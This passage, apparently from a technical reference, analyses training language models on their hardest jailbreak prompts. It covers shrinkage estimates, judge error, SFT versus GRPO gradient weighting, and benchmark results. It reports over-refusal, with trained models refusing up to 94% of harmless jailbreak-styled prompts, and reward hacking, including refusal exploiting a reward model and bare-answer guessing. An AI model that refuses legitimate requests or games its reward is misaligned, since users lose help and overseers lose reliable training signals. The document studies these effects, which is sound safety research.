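This pulls the raw rate $k/n$ towards the average rate across all prompts, an effect called shrinkage. The pull weakens as the number of responses grows.

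At 64 responses per prompt, the correction is small. A raw rate of 78.1% (50 in 64) becomes 76.5%, and 9.4% (6 in 64) stays at 9.4% because it is already close to the average. Since $n$ is the same for every prompt, more harmful responses always mean a higher corrected rate. Shrinkage therefore can't change the order of the prompts, and would have selected the same hardest half. The main difference is for prompts with no failures, whose estimated rate becomes about 0.2% instead of 0.

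Shrinkage can change the order of prompts when some have fewer responses than others. A prompt with 1 harmful response in 4 has a raw rate of 25%, which is higher than the 21.9% for a prompt with 14 in 64. The corrected rates are 20.9% and 21.6%, so the second prompt ranks as harder. A developer who samples some prompts less to save computation would need a correction like this, or the ranking would fill up with prompts that happened to produce a few harmful responses.

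The Beta distribution is an assumption. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues for a log-normal distribution of per-prompt rates instead, which implies fewer prompts with rates extremely close to zero.

### Sampling where it matters

Sampling 64 responses to every prompt is wasteful if the goal is only to identify the hardest half of the prompts. A prompt with 20 harmful responses in its first 30 is almost certainly in that half, and further sampling would only refine its rank.

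Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. The algorithm keeps a separate Beta distribution for each prompt and updates it after every response. It then chooses the prompt for which another response should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a chosen threshold.

The algorithm was tested on 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, put to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at temperature 1. The task was to estimate how many requests the model refuses more often than a given threshold. For thresholds of 80% or lower, the algorithm needed 54–84% fewer responses than sampling all requests equally to reach the same accuracy. At a threshold of 95%, it did no better than equal sampling, because it kept sampling the many requests with refusal rates near or above 95%.

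Hard-example mining falls between these two cases. A cutoff of 9.4% harmful responses corresponds to 90.6% safe ones, so it isn't clear how much computation the algorithm would save. Kher and colleagues also treat the prompts as unrelated and leave pooling information across them to future work. Feng and colleagues' fitted curve would be one way to pool it, by giving each new prompt a realistic starting estimate.

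### Dependence on temperature

The harmful rate also depends on the sampling temperature, and lowering the temperature should shrink the pool. In the earlier example of a model with two possible openings, the model complies 12% of the time at temperature 1, so 64 responses will almost certainly include a failure. At temperature 0.5, it complies only 1.8% of the time, and there is a 31% chance that 64 responses will include no failures, in which case the prompt drops out of the pool. If the compliant opening has the higher score instead, a lower temperature makes the prompt more likely to fail every time, which also removes it from the pool.

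In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of sampling settings and drew 49 responses per prompt for each combination. The average chance of a harmful response on a single try stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chances for individual prompts changed much more. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to get a harmful response, while others went from a practically zero chance to a small one.

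An average rate can stay the same while the set of eligible prompts changes. In the workshop paper, the 8B model's average harmful rate at temperature 1 is about 10%, close to the 11.5% attack success rate (ASR) that Gupta and colleagues measured with greedy decoding on separate WildJailbreak prompts. For the 3B model, the figures are about 12% and 20.1%. Different test prompts may explain part of this gap, but the 3B model may also be more likely to fail under greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token. If so, a ranking made at temperature 1 would miss some of the prompts that matter under greedy decoding.

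### When the judges are wrong

Judges make two kinds of error, flagging safe responses and missing harmful ones. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the combined effect. If a proportion $\theta$ of responses is truly harmful, the expected measured rate is

$$\text{TPR}\cdot\theta + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\theta),$$

where TPR (true-positive rate) is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR (false-positive rate) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. In one of their examples, a judge that is 80% accurate on two equally unsafe systems reports rates of 60% and 46%, only because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The same could happen with two prompts that are equally hard.

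**False positives** mostly affect the easy end of the ranking. A three-judge vote keeps them rare as long as the judges err independently. If each judge wrongly flagged 3% of safe responses, two or more would agree on the same mistake about 0.3% of the time. That still matters over 64 responses. The chance that a perfectly safe prompt gets at least one false flag is

$$1 - 0.997^{64} \approx 17\%,$$

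and one flag is enough to make the prompt eligible.

The counts from the 8B model suggest that a uniform error rate could be no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, at least 500 prompts should have had exactly one flagged response, but only about 470 did. Even with a 0.3% error rate, nearly all the prompts that entered the pool by mistake would have one or two flags in 64. Requiring three flags would let in only about 1 in 1,000 perfectly safe prompts, and the cutoff of 6 in 64 excludes practically all of them. Training on the hardest half is therefore well protected against rare, random false positives, but not against judges that repeatedly make the same mistake on one prompt.

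**False negatives** are a bigger problem for hard prompts, because the training targets come from the responses that the judges accept as safe. If the judges miss 5% of harmful responses and a prompt's true harmful rate is 50 in 64, about 15% of the accepted responses will be harmful, and the model may be trained to give one of them. For a prompt with a true rate of 6 in 64, the figure is only about 0.5%. The problem is worst when all 64 responses are harmful. At the same miss rate, there is a more than 96% chance that the judges would accept at least one of them, and the prompt would then enter the pool near the top with only harmful responses available as "safe" targets.

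### How reliable are safety judges?

Recent measurements of judge accuracy vary widely, mainly with the kind of response. WildGuard does well on single responses to single prompts. In *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a human annotator agreed with it on 525 of 540 responses (97.2%), and on 96.1% of the responses to harmful prompts. In *MUSE* (2026), WildGuard agreed with a GPT-5.2-based judge on 98.3% of 1,175 responses to direct requests, with 2 false positives. But it matched human labels on only 72.9% of 140 responses from multi-turn adversarial conversations.

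*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its three-evaluator system, the closest parallel to a three-judge vote, against human labels on 600 responses from four models under jailbreak attempts. The system wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe responses and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. If the judges in the workshop paper missed the same share of harmful responses, nearly half of the responses they accepted for the prompt with a true harmful rate of 50 in 64 would be harmful. The evaluators, models and prompts are different, so this is not an estimate for WildJailbreak. But it suggests that a sample of training targets is worth checking by hand, starting with the hardest prompts.

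Llama Guard tends to mark harmless answers as unsafe. *MultiBreak* (2026) found many such errors when it compared judges with human labels on multi-turn jailbreaks. Two newer judges in the same study gave attack success rates about 30% apart on the same models.

Judges share some mistakes, which a vote can't correct. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously on responses to a request and were still wrong by human standards. When all the other judges had mislabeled a response, the remaining judge was right only 17% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such errors are probably less common outside that study's pre-flagged sample, but Llama Guard 3 was one of the judges tested. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that the model fails on it, which a cutoff of 6 in 64 already requires.

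Disagreement among judges can also make a prompt look more mixed than it is. Larsen had two judge models label about 35,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges agreed on 89.1%. Across all settings, 26.8% of prompts had responses with different labels. That figure fell to 17.5% when Larsen counted only the responses on which both judges agreed. Some of the drop may reflect responses that are borderline, so Larsen doesn't treat all of it as judge error.

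A judge can give different labels to identical responses. When Larsen's main judge labeled pairs of identical responses, the two labels differed in 0.44% of Llama pairs and 3.61% of Qwen pairs. That judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably explains part of the inconsistency. Gupta and colleagues ran their judges with greedy decoding, which should avoid most of it.

The definition of failure matters as much as accuracy in detecting it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, gave Llama 2 7B each of 50 unmodified harmful requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. A search for refusal phrases found at least one failure for every request. A language model that scored responses for how specific and convincing they were found failures for only half of the requests, so the other 25 would count as never failing. Some of the responses were incoherent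 or off topic, so they contained no refusal but gave no help. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing a judge on the whole procedure, including the step that looks for one failure among many responses, because that step multiplies false positives.

### What the harmful rate leaves out

The harmful rate counts failures and ignores how bad they are. Ten vague but mildly harmful responses in 64 give the same score as ten sets of precise, usable instructions. A graded score could tell these prompts apart. StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, comes with instructions for a judge to rate a response's specificity $s$ and convincingness $c$ from 1 to 5. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, the combined score is

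$$z = (1 - r)\,\frac{s + c - 2}{8},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, and one rated 5 on both scores 1. Averaged over 64 responses, with refusals as the rest, the prompt with ten vague responses would score 0.04 and the one with ten precise responses 0.16. The drawback is that judges would have to get two finer ratings right, when they already make mistakes with a yes-or-no label.

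The rate also does not measure how varied the harmful responses are. A prompt that produces 30 nearly identical harmful responses would have the same rate as one that produces 30 that differ in what they reveal. Gupta and colleagues propose adding severity and variety to the score in future work, because a prompt with many distinct harmful responses may indicate a broader weakness.

A prompt's difficulty score depends on the model that produced the responses and doesn't show whether the prompt is hard in general. A developer therefore can't assume that a ranking made with one model will suit another, even a closely related one. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models can differ in this way even when their training is the same. The study's judge labeled many responses as compliance that people considered refusals, which makes exact comparisons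 between models harder. Scoring the prompts again for each new model requires another 320,000 responses, but reusing an old ranking risks training on failures that the new model doesn't have.

The score also depends on a prompt's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had a language model rephrase each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around safety training, and estimated the probability of a harmful output for every version. Rephrasing often changed this probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about one in eight million for the original and 28% for the worst version. So a prompt with no failures in 64 responses can be a close paraphrase of one that would rank in the hardest third of the pool.

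## Why should a hard prompt teach the model more than an easy one?

A prompt with a higher harmful rate isn't obviously more useful for training, because supervised fine-tuning uses only a safe response, not the harmful responses that determined the rate. Gupta and colleagues leave out the easier half of their prompt pool because they say it adds almost no adversarial signal, but they don't derive how that signal depends on the harmful rate.

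If a model answers a prompt safely 98 times in 100, a randomly chosen safe response is probably what it would have written anyway, so training on that response changes little on average. If the model answers safely only 10 times in 100, a safe response is unusual for it, and training on one shifts probability away from harmful responses. The calculation below shows this. It is this reference's own, although Davis and Recht (2025) prove closely related results in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

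### The pull of a safe response

Training follows a gradient. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, let

$$g(y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

be the direction in which the weights $\theta$ must move to raise the log-probability of that response fastest. Supervised fine-tuning on $y$ takes a small step in this direction.

Averaged over all the responses that the model gives at temperature 1, this gradient is zero:

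$$\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, g(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so a change that makes some responses more likely must make others less likely.

Now divide the responses into safe and harmful ones. With a harmful rate of $h$ and average gradients $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{harm}}$, the same equation becomes

$$(1-h)\,g_{\text{safe}} + h\,g_{\text{harm}} = 0.$$

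Let $D = g_{\text{safe}} - g_{\text{harm}}$, the direction that favours safe responses over harmful ones. Replacing $g_{\text{harm}}$ with $g_{\text{safe}} - D$ gives

$$g_{\text{safe}} = hD.$$

On average, training on a randomly chosen safe response pushes the model towards safety in proportion to how often it answers the prompt harmfully. The rest of the gradient favours that particular response over other safe ones, and averages out over many responses.

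In the earlier example, the model has only two possible openings, so the gap between their scores is all there is to train, and $D$ is exactly 1 whatever the gap. If the model opens with the compliant answer 12% of the time, training on the refusal widens the gap with a push of 0.12, compared with 0.02 if it does so 2% of the time.

The counts in the previous section imply that the 8B model's average harmful rate is about 38% on the harder half of its pool, 4% on the easier half and 21% on a random half. If $D$ is equally large for all prompts, a prompt from the harder half pushes about nine times as hard as one from the easier half, but only 1.8 times as hard as one from a random half.

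### Why reinforcement learning favours the middle

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on all of its sampled responses. The simplest version, plain policy gradient, multiplies each response's gradient by its reward, here 1 for a safe response and 0 for a harmful one. A share $1-h$ of the responses are safe, so the average push is $h(1-h)D$. A very hard prompt has little effect because the model rarely produces a safe response to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem by always training on a safe response.

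GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares responses to the same prompt with one another. It samples a group of $G$ responses, often eight, and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If seven of eight responses are safe, each safe one gets an advantage of 0.38 and the harmful one gets −2.65. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. (Full versions also limit how far the model can move in one step.)

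For rewards of 0 and 1, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that a group with $k$ safe responses gives an update of exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\bigl(\bar g_{\text{safe}} - \bar g_{\text{harm}}\bigr),$$

where the bars denote averages within the group. In large groups, this approaches $\sqrt{h(1-h)}\,D$. The table gives the size of the push as a multiple of $D$. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because changing the learning rate rescales a whole column.

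| Harmful rate | SFT: $h$ | Plain policy gradient: $h(1-h)$ | GRPO, large groups: $\sqrt{h(1-h)}$ | GRPO, groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

In supervised fine-tuning, a prompt that the model answers harmfully 90% of the time produces an update nine times as large as one it answers harmfully 10% of the time. In both kinds of reinforcement learning, these two prompts produce equally large updates, and the largest updates come from prompts with a harmful rate of 50%. Sorting prompts from highest to lowest harmful rate therefore suits supervised fine-tuning but could be a poor choice for GRPO.

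Researchers disagree about which weighting is best. Davis and Recht show that each method maximizes a different function of the probability of success. Training only on sampled successes maximizes the logarithm of that probability, so going from 10% to 20% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%. Plain policy gradient maximizes the probability itself, and GRPO maximizes approximately the arcsine of its square root. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm or the arcsine to the plain probability, since a flexible enough model would reach the same optimum under all three.

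*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) favours the logarithm because it gives more weight to hard inputs, and reports better results than GRPO in every setting tested. *DisCO* (2025) derives the same two reinforcement-learning weights as in the table but treats them as a flaw. On this view, training shouldn't give less weight to a question the model gets right 90% of the time, because the model still makes mistakes on it.

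### Groups that teach nothing

If all the responses in a group get the same reward, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from this zero-variance group. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO therefore treats a group of eight safe responses the same as a group of eight unsafe ones. This matters little for the safe group, but it leaves the model's worst failures uncorrected when every response is unsafe.

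The chance of a zero-variance group is $(1-h)^G + h^G$. For groups of eight, this chance is 85% at a harmful rate of 2%, 43% at 10% or 90%, and under 1% at 50%. This is why the last column of the table falls below the large-group formula at extreme rates.

Such groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that 58.8% of 16,882 training steps in a GRPO run on competition mathematics had zero variance, and the share rose as training went on. Bay and Yearick used Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate a rate of 44% for groups of eight and still 17% for groups of 64.

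Gupta and colleagues measured how often an 8B model responded harmfully to 5,000 prompts. Their rates imply that about 70% of groups of eight responses would have zero variance, and nearly all of these would be entirely safe. For the reasoning models that Chen and colleagues studied, half of the groups were entirely unsafe. Developers can filter out zero-variance groups during training, but this doesn't help a model learn from prompts that it always fails.

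Supervised fine-tuning also teaches the model nothing at a harmful rate of 0, because every response is then safe and the average gradient over all responses is zero. Its push is strongest close to 100%, but there may be no safe response to train on. If the push counts as zero when none of a prompt's 64 responses is safe, the average push is $h(1-h^{64})D$. This grows until the harmful rate reaches about 94%, then falls to zero at 100%.

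A safe response from another source could make these prompts useful for training. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a safer model could write one and the target model could then rephrase it in its own style. Chen and colleagues supplement GRPO with supervised training on prepared safe responses and make several other changes. On WildJailbreak prompts, 34.5% of responses from Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, were harmful after ordinary GRPO, compared with 2.4% after their full method.

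### What the calculation assumes

The result $g_{\text{safe}} = hD$ is exact only for the first update, when the model is still the one that produced the responses. In the workshop paper, training on the hardest half takes about 120 updates of ten prompts each. The model's harmful rates change during training, while the target responses stay the same.

The calculation also assumes complete responses and a loss summed over tokens. Gupta and colleagues truncated training examples at 1,024 tokens, so if a long response turns harmful only after that point, $D$ doesn't include the difference. Training software often averages the loss over tokens. The gradients then don't cancel exactly, because each token of a short refusal counts for more than each token of a long answer.

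The most doubtful assumption is that $D$ has a similar size for every prompt. *SERA* (2026) notes that gradients from different prompts don't necessarily point in the same direction. A prompt with a harmful rate of 40% could teach more than one with 80% if its $D$ is larger or applies to more of the other prompts. Gupta and colleagues don't report gradients, so their results can't show whether this happens.

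A bigger push does not always produce a bigger improvement on the same prompt. When the model takes a small step of $hD$, its harmful rate on that prompt falls in proportion to $h^2(1-h)$, which is largest at a harmful rate of two thirds. The fall is smaller at 90% than at 50% because the probability of a safe response is still low and changes slowly. The effect on other prompts depends on the push itself, which keeps growing with $h$.

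Finally, the optimizer weakens the link between gradient size and step size. The workshop paper uses AdamW, which divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. Doubling every gradient in a run therefore leaves the step length about the same. Hard prompts should still have an advantage, because more of each step goes in the direction of $D$ and less into the wording of one particular response. But that advantage may be smaller than the ratio of 1.8 suggests.

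### A test from mathematics

In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) tested whether hard examples teach more under GRPO. One of their two tasks was GSM8K, which has 7,473 grade-school mathematics problems for training. They sampled five answers to each problem from the model before GRPO training and scored difficulty by the share that were correct. Then they trained separate copies of the model on the hardest tenth of the problems, the easiest tenth, a tenth around the median and a random tenth. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps with groups of eight answers.

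| Gain on GSM8K, in points | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tenth | 34.2 | 39.4 | 37.3 |
| Random tenth | 29.5 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Medium tenth | 26.7 | 24.3 | 28.5 |
| Easiest tenth | 3.5 | 8.3 | 14.9 |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave the best results for every model. It beat training on the easiest tenth by 22 to 31 points but beat training on a random tenth by only 1 to 5, so avoiding easy problems mattered much more than finding the hardest ones.

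On the other task, following objects through a series of swaps, training on the hardest tenth of the problems beat training on a random tenth by 4 to 15 points. This time the difficulty scores came from ten answers per problem. But the training pool had only 125 problems, so each run trained on about 12.

These results seem to contradict the prediction that reinforcement learning favours prompts of medium difficulty. Pikus and colleagues explain that the models soon solved the easy problems every time, after which those problems produced only zero-variance groups, while hard problems kept producing a mixture of right and wrong answers. On GSM8K, 30–40% of training steps had mixed groups when models trained on the hardest tenth of problems, compared with 18–22% for a random tenth and 4–8% for the easiest. Across models, tasks and selections, the share of such "learnable" steps explained about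 two thirds of the variation in gains ($R^2 = 0.66$).

The scores were also coarse. A problem with no correct answers in five tries could still have a true success rate of up to about 45%, so some of the "hardest" problems were probably of medium difficulty from the start.

More learnable steps did not always bring much more improvement. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the hardest tenth of prompts, 55% of steps had mixed groups and the model gained 40.3 points. With the easiest tenth, only 21% of steps had them, but the model still gained 36.5 points.

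It is also unclear how much mathematics the models learned. A gain of 34 points is possible only from a starting score of 66% or less, yet Chen and colleagues measured 84.7% on GSM8K for Qwen3-4B before any training. Pikus and colleagues used compressed versions of the models, which may explain some of the difference. Some of the gain could also come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

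*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, largely because it defines "hard" differently. It classes a problem as hard if the untrained model failed it in all eight tries, and as medium if the model solved it at least once but not every time. (An alternative definition in the paper also counts problems solved every time as medium.) The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training on each group.

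| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.9 | 36.1 |
| All | 37.6 | 46.7 |
| Easy: 8 of 8 correct | 33.6 | 43.0 |
| Medium | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Hard: 0 of 8 correct | 31.9 | 35.5 |

This is consistent with how GRPO weights problems. Problems that the model practically never solves produce almost no groups with both correct and incorrect answers, and training on them left the larger model slightly worse than before.

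The model can also learn the wrong lesson from rare successes. On one hard geometry problem, it occasionally got the reward by stating the correct number without any reasoning. Training on this problem alone cut the average response from 511 tokens to 46 and accuracy on a 500-problem test from 65.0% to 48.4%. Training on a different hard problem alone raised accuracy on the same test to 71.4%. Two prompts with the same difficulty score can therefore have very different effects, so it is risky to assume that $D$ is alike across prompts.

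Supervised fine-tuning on hard prompts could have the same weakness, since the only response that passes as safe may be incoherent or off topic.

### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Pikus and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning. Their hard problems helped because they kept producing mixed groups, which supervised fine-tuning doesn't need once it has a safe response to copy. If hard prompts help there, it must be for another reason, such as the factor $h$ in the calculation above.

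A model can respond correctly to every harmful prompt by refusing, but it can't get a high score on mathematics problems without solving many of them, because no single answer is correct for all of them.

If most of the safe responses are refusals, then $D$ points towards refusing for nearly every harmful prompt, so training on one prompt also makes the model safer on others. But $D$ may also point towards refusing for a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak. If so, training on a prompt with a high harmful rate pushes the model harder towards refusing both kinds of prompt.

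There are signs that reinforcement learning with safety rewards can make models refuse more often, though not consistently. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, refusals of harmless prompts rose after ordinary GRPO from 0.4% to 25.6% in one of four models and by at most about 5 percentage points in the others. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found that GRPO performed poorly on a safety task where a trained model supplied the rewards. The paper suggests that the model being trained exploited weaknesses in the reward model and fell back on refusing.

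## What happens when a model is trained on its hardest adversarial prompts?

Training on the hardest half of the eligible pool made both Llama models much harder to jailbreak, but it also raised their refusal rate on harmless prompts written like jailbreaks from 14–22% to 80–94%. When Gupta and colleagues added harmless prompts of this kind to the training data, the rate fell to 49–73%, but the models lost part of the safety gain.

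### The design of the experiment

For each model, Gupta and colleagues built five training sets.

| Training set | Prompts | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | The eligible pool | Highest harmful rate first |
| Random | The eligible pool | Random |
| Control | The same number of plain benign prompts | Random |
| Hard-Mixed | The Hard set plus an equal number of adversarially framed benign prompts | Alternating, hardest first |
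| Random-Mixed | The Random set plus the same benign prompts | Alternating |

Pure training uses the Hard or Random set, and mixed training uses either of the last two. Each run goes through its set once, from top to bottom, and the paper reports results from the halfway point. By then, the Hard run has covered the hardest half of the pool (1,194 prompts for the 8B model and 1,244 for the 3B model). Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the halfway point after looking at the distribution of harmful rates.

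Each eligible prompt has the same target in every training set, so differences between runs can't come from different targets for the same prompt. The control's targets are also the model's own responses, sampled once per prompt at temperature 1 and not filtered. The control contains no harmful prompts, so it shows how much fine-tuning alone changes a model.

The LoRA adapters have rank 16 and cover the query and value matrices in each attention layer. On the 8B model they contain about 6.8 million trainable parameters, less than 0.1% of the model's weights. The learning rate peaks at 0.0001 early in the run and falls to about half that by the halfway point, so the hardest prompts get the largest updates. The paper lists a single random seed and doesn't report variation between runs.

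Three of the six test sets measure the attack success rate (ASR). They contain adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, similar prompts from WildGuardMix (a dataset released with the WildGuard judge), and clearly harmful requests from ClearHarm. The other three measure over-refusal. Two contain adversarially framed benign prompts, one from WildJailbreak and one from WildGuardMix, and the third contains plain benign prompts from WildGuardMix. The usual three judges vote on harmfulness, while WildGuard alone labels refusals. None of the tests measures general abilities such as mathematics.

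### Results of training on harmful prompts alone

Pure training on the hardest half nearly eliminated harmful responses on all three safety tests.

| Test set | 8B untrained | 8B control | 8B hardest half | 3B untrained | 3B control | 3B hardest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 11.5% | 12.8% | 2.1% | 20.1% | 11.8% | 1.1% |
| WildGuardMix, ASR | 3.2% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
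| ClearHarm, ASR | 1.1% | 6.8% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak adversarial benign, refused | 22.4% | 32.4% | 83.8% | 14.3% | 17.6% | 90.0% |
| WildGuardMix adversarial benign, refused | 20.2% | 28.4% | 80.4% | 21.8% | 28.1% | 94.1% |
| WildGuardMix plain benign, refused | 4.5% | 4.7% | 32.0% | 5.1% | 4.1% | 55.1% |

Training on the hardest adversarial prompts made the models refuse far more benign prompts. The percentages for WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts fit a test set of 210. If that is the right size, the 8B model refused 47 of them before training and 176 after. Refusals also rose on plain benign prompts, which don't look like jailbreaks. After training, the 8B model refused about a third of these and the 3B model more than half.

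The control shows that fine-tuning alone did not cause most of these refusals. In the control, refusals of adversarial benign prompts rose by 3–10 points, compared with 60–76 points after training on the hardest half, and refusals of plain benign prompts hardly changed.

On the 3B model, training on plain benign prompts, the control, cut the WildJailbreak ASR from 20.1% to 11.8%, which is 44% of the fall that the hardest half produced. Comparing the 3B result with the untrained model therefore overstates the effect of the hardest half. Compared with the control, the hardest half lowers ASR by 10.7 points on both models.

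It isn't clear why the 3B control had this effect. Its targets are ordinary samples from the model, and the average gradient over such samples is zero, so the control should barely change the model. Greedy decoding could magnify a small random drift, since a slight change in scores can make a refusal the most likely opening. A control run twice as long gave an ASR of 15.7%, which also suggests drift rather than steady improvement. If so, differences of a few points between single runs on the 3B model don't mean much.

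Both controls also made the models answer more ClearHarm requests harmfully. The rate rose from 1.1% to 6.8% on the 8B model and from 8.0% to 10.6% on the 3B model. In the longer runs, it reached 8.1% and 16.6%. This fits *DataShield*'s earlier observation that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, even when the new data is harmless.

### Why the models refuse harmless prompts

Over-refusal probably occurs because pure training includes no check on how the model responds to harmless prompts. This is an inference that Gupta and colleagues did not test separately. A refusal is a safe response to every prompt in the eligible pool, so a model can fit much of the training data by refusing more often in general. If it starts refusing harmless prompts, the training loss does not rise. In object detection, OHEM restores the balance by scoring every region, but pure training has no equivalent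 step.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that harmful training prompts also contain harmless wording, and that training teaches the model to associate this wording with refusal. To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a locked filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help getting documents out of the cabinet legally and securely.

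The experiment used a version of Llama 3 8B already modified to refuse very little. The model refused 3.6% of the close, harmless rewrites before safety training, and all of them after supervised fine-tuning on harmful prompts with refusals as targets. For looser rewrites, which dropped details such as the filing cabinet, refusals rose from 2.0% to 96.4%. When benign data made up 80% of the weight in the loss, the model refused 71.4% of the close rewrites and 45.4% of the loose ones, so refusal depended on how closely a prompt resembled the harmful training data.

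A second test compared Llama 2's internal representations of prompts after a related kind of safety training. The ordinary prompts that the model refused were represented more like the harmless rewrites than the prompts it answered were. However, Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and their training prompts were plain requests rather than jailbreaks.

In the workshop paper, harmful and harmless prompts would share the wording of the role-play and the elaborate set-up. Phrases such as "Can you help me" could also become tied to refusal, which may be why refusals of plain benign prompts rose too.

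Over-refusal was worse in the smaller model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it has less capacity to tell harmless prompts from real jailbreaks. Its training prompts also had a slightly higher average harmful rate (about 42%, against 38% for the 8B model), which may have contributed, but that difference seems too small to explain the gap in refusals.

### Adding adversarially framed benign prompts

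Mixed training adds harmless prompts back to the training data. Gupta and colleagues started with 3,000 adversarially framed benign prompts from WildJailbreak, sampled four responses to each, and dropped the prompts for which WildGuard labelled all four as refusals. For each remaining prompt, they chose the target response at random from the non-refusals.

Training then alternates between harmful and benign prompts, starting with the hardest harmful one, so each batch of ten contains five of each. The harmful prompts, their targets and their order are the same as in pure training. Because the mixed set is twice as long, reaching the same point in the harmful prompts takes twice as many updates, about 240 on the 8B model.

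The table shows the results for the hardest half, with changes in percentage points.

| Test set | 8B mixed | Change from untrained | Change from pure | 3B mixed | Change from untrained | Change from pure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, ASR | 5.1% | −6.4 | +3.0 | 3.4% | −16.7 | +2.3 |
| WildGuardMix, ASR | 2.9% | −0.3 | +2.6 | 1.8% | −4.7 | +1.8 |
| ClearHarm, ASR | 0.1% | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0% | −8.0 | 0.0 |
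| WildJailbreak adversarial benign, refused | 49.0% | +26.6 | −34.8 | 66.2% | +51.9 | −23.8 |
| WildGuardMix adversarial benign, refused | 51.2% | +31.0 | −29.2 | 72.5% | +50.7 | −21.6 |
| WildGuardMix plain benign, refused | 14.3% | +9.8 | −17.7 | 19.0% | +13.9 | −36.1 |

Mixing removed roughly half of the extra refusals of adversarial benign prompts on the 8B model and about 30% on the 3B model. It worked better for plain benign prompts, removing about two thirds of the extra refusals on the 8B model and nearly three quarters on the 3B model, even though the training set contained none of them. (Random-Mixed refused fewer adversarial benign prompts than Hard-Mixed but had a higher ASR on WildJailbreak.)

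The choice of benign prompts may be one reason why so many refusals remain. By the same reasoning as for safe responses, training on a compliant response has more effect when the model often refuses the prompt. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall, but only about 9% on the prompts that passed the filter. The filter removed the prompts that the model had refused all four times, where training on a compliant response would have had the most effect. Gupta and colleagues rank only the harmful prompts by difficulty, but they could also have ranked the benign ones by refusal rate.

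This can't be the whole explanation. As the model starts to refuse more benign prompts, the loss on the compliant targets rises and pushes the model back toward complying, so the two halves of the data should have balanced out before refusals reached 49%. Perhaps refusing generalizes more easily than complying, since most refusals resemble one another, while helpful answers differ from prompt to prompt.

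The amount of data probably matters too, since mixing worked far better for Jiang and colleagues, who trained a base model on many more examples.

Gupta and colleagues argue that the benign prompts should look like jailbreaks, because plain ones don't teach the model to tell harmless prompts from jailbreaks. They didn't test a mixture with plain benign prompts. Xue and colleagues made a similar comparison between about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and 248 harmless prompts derived from their harmful training data.

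| Modified Llama 3 8B | Untrained | With Alpaca | With 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, hard prompts from OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Refused, general questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| ASR on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

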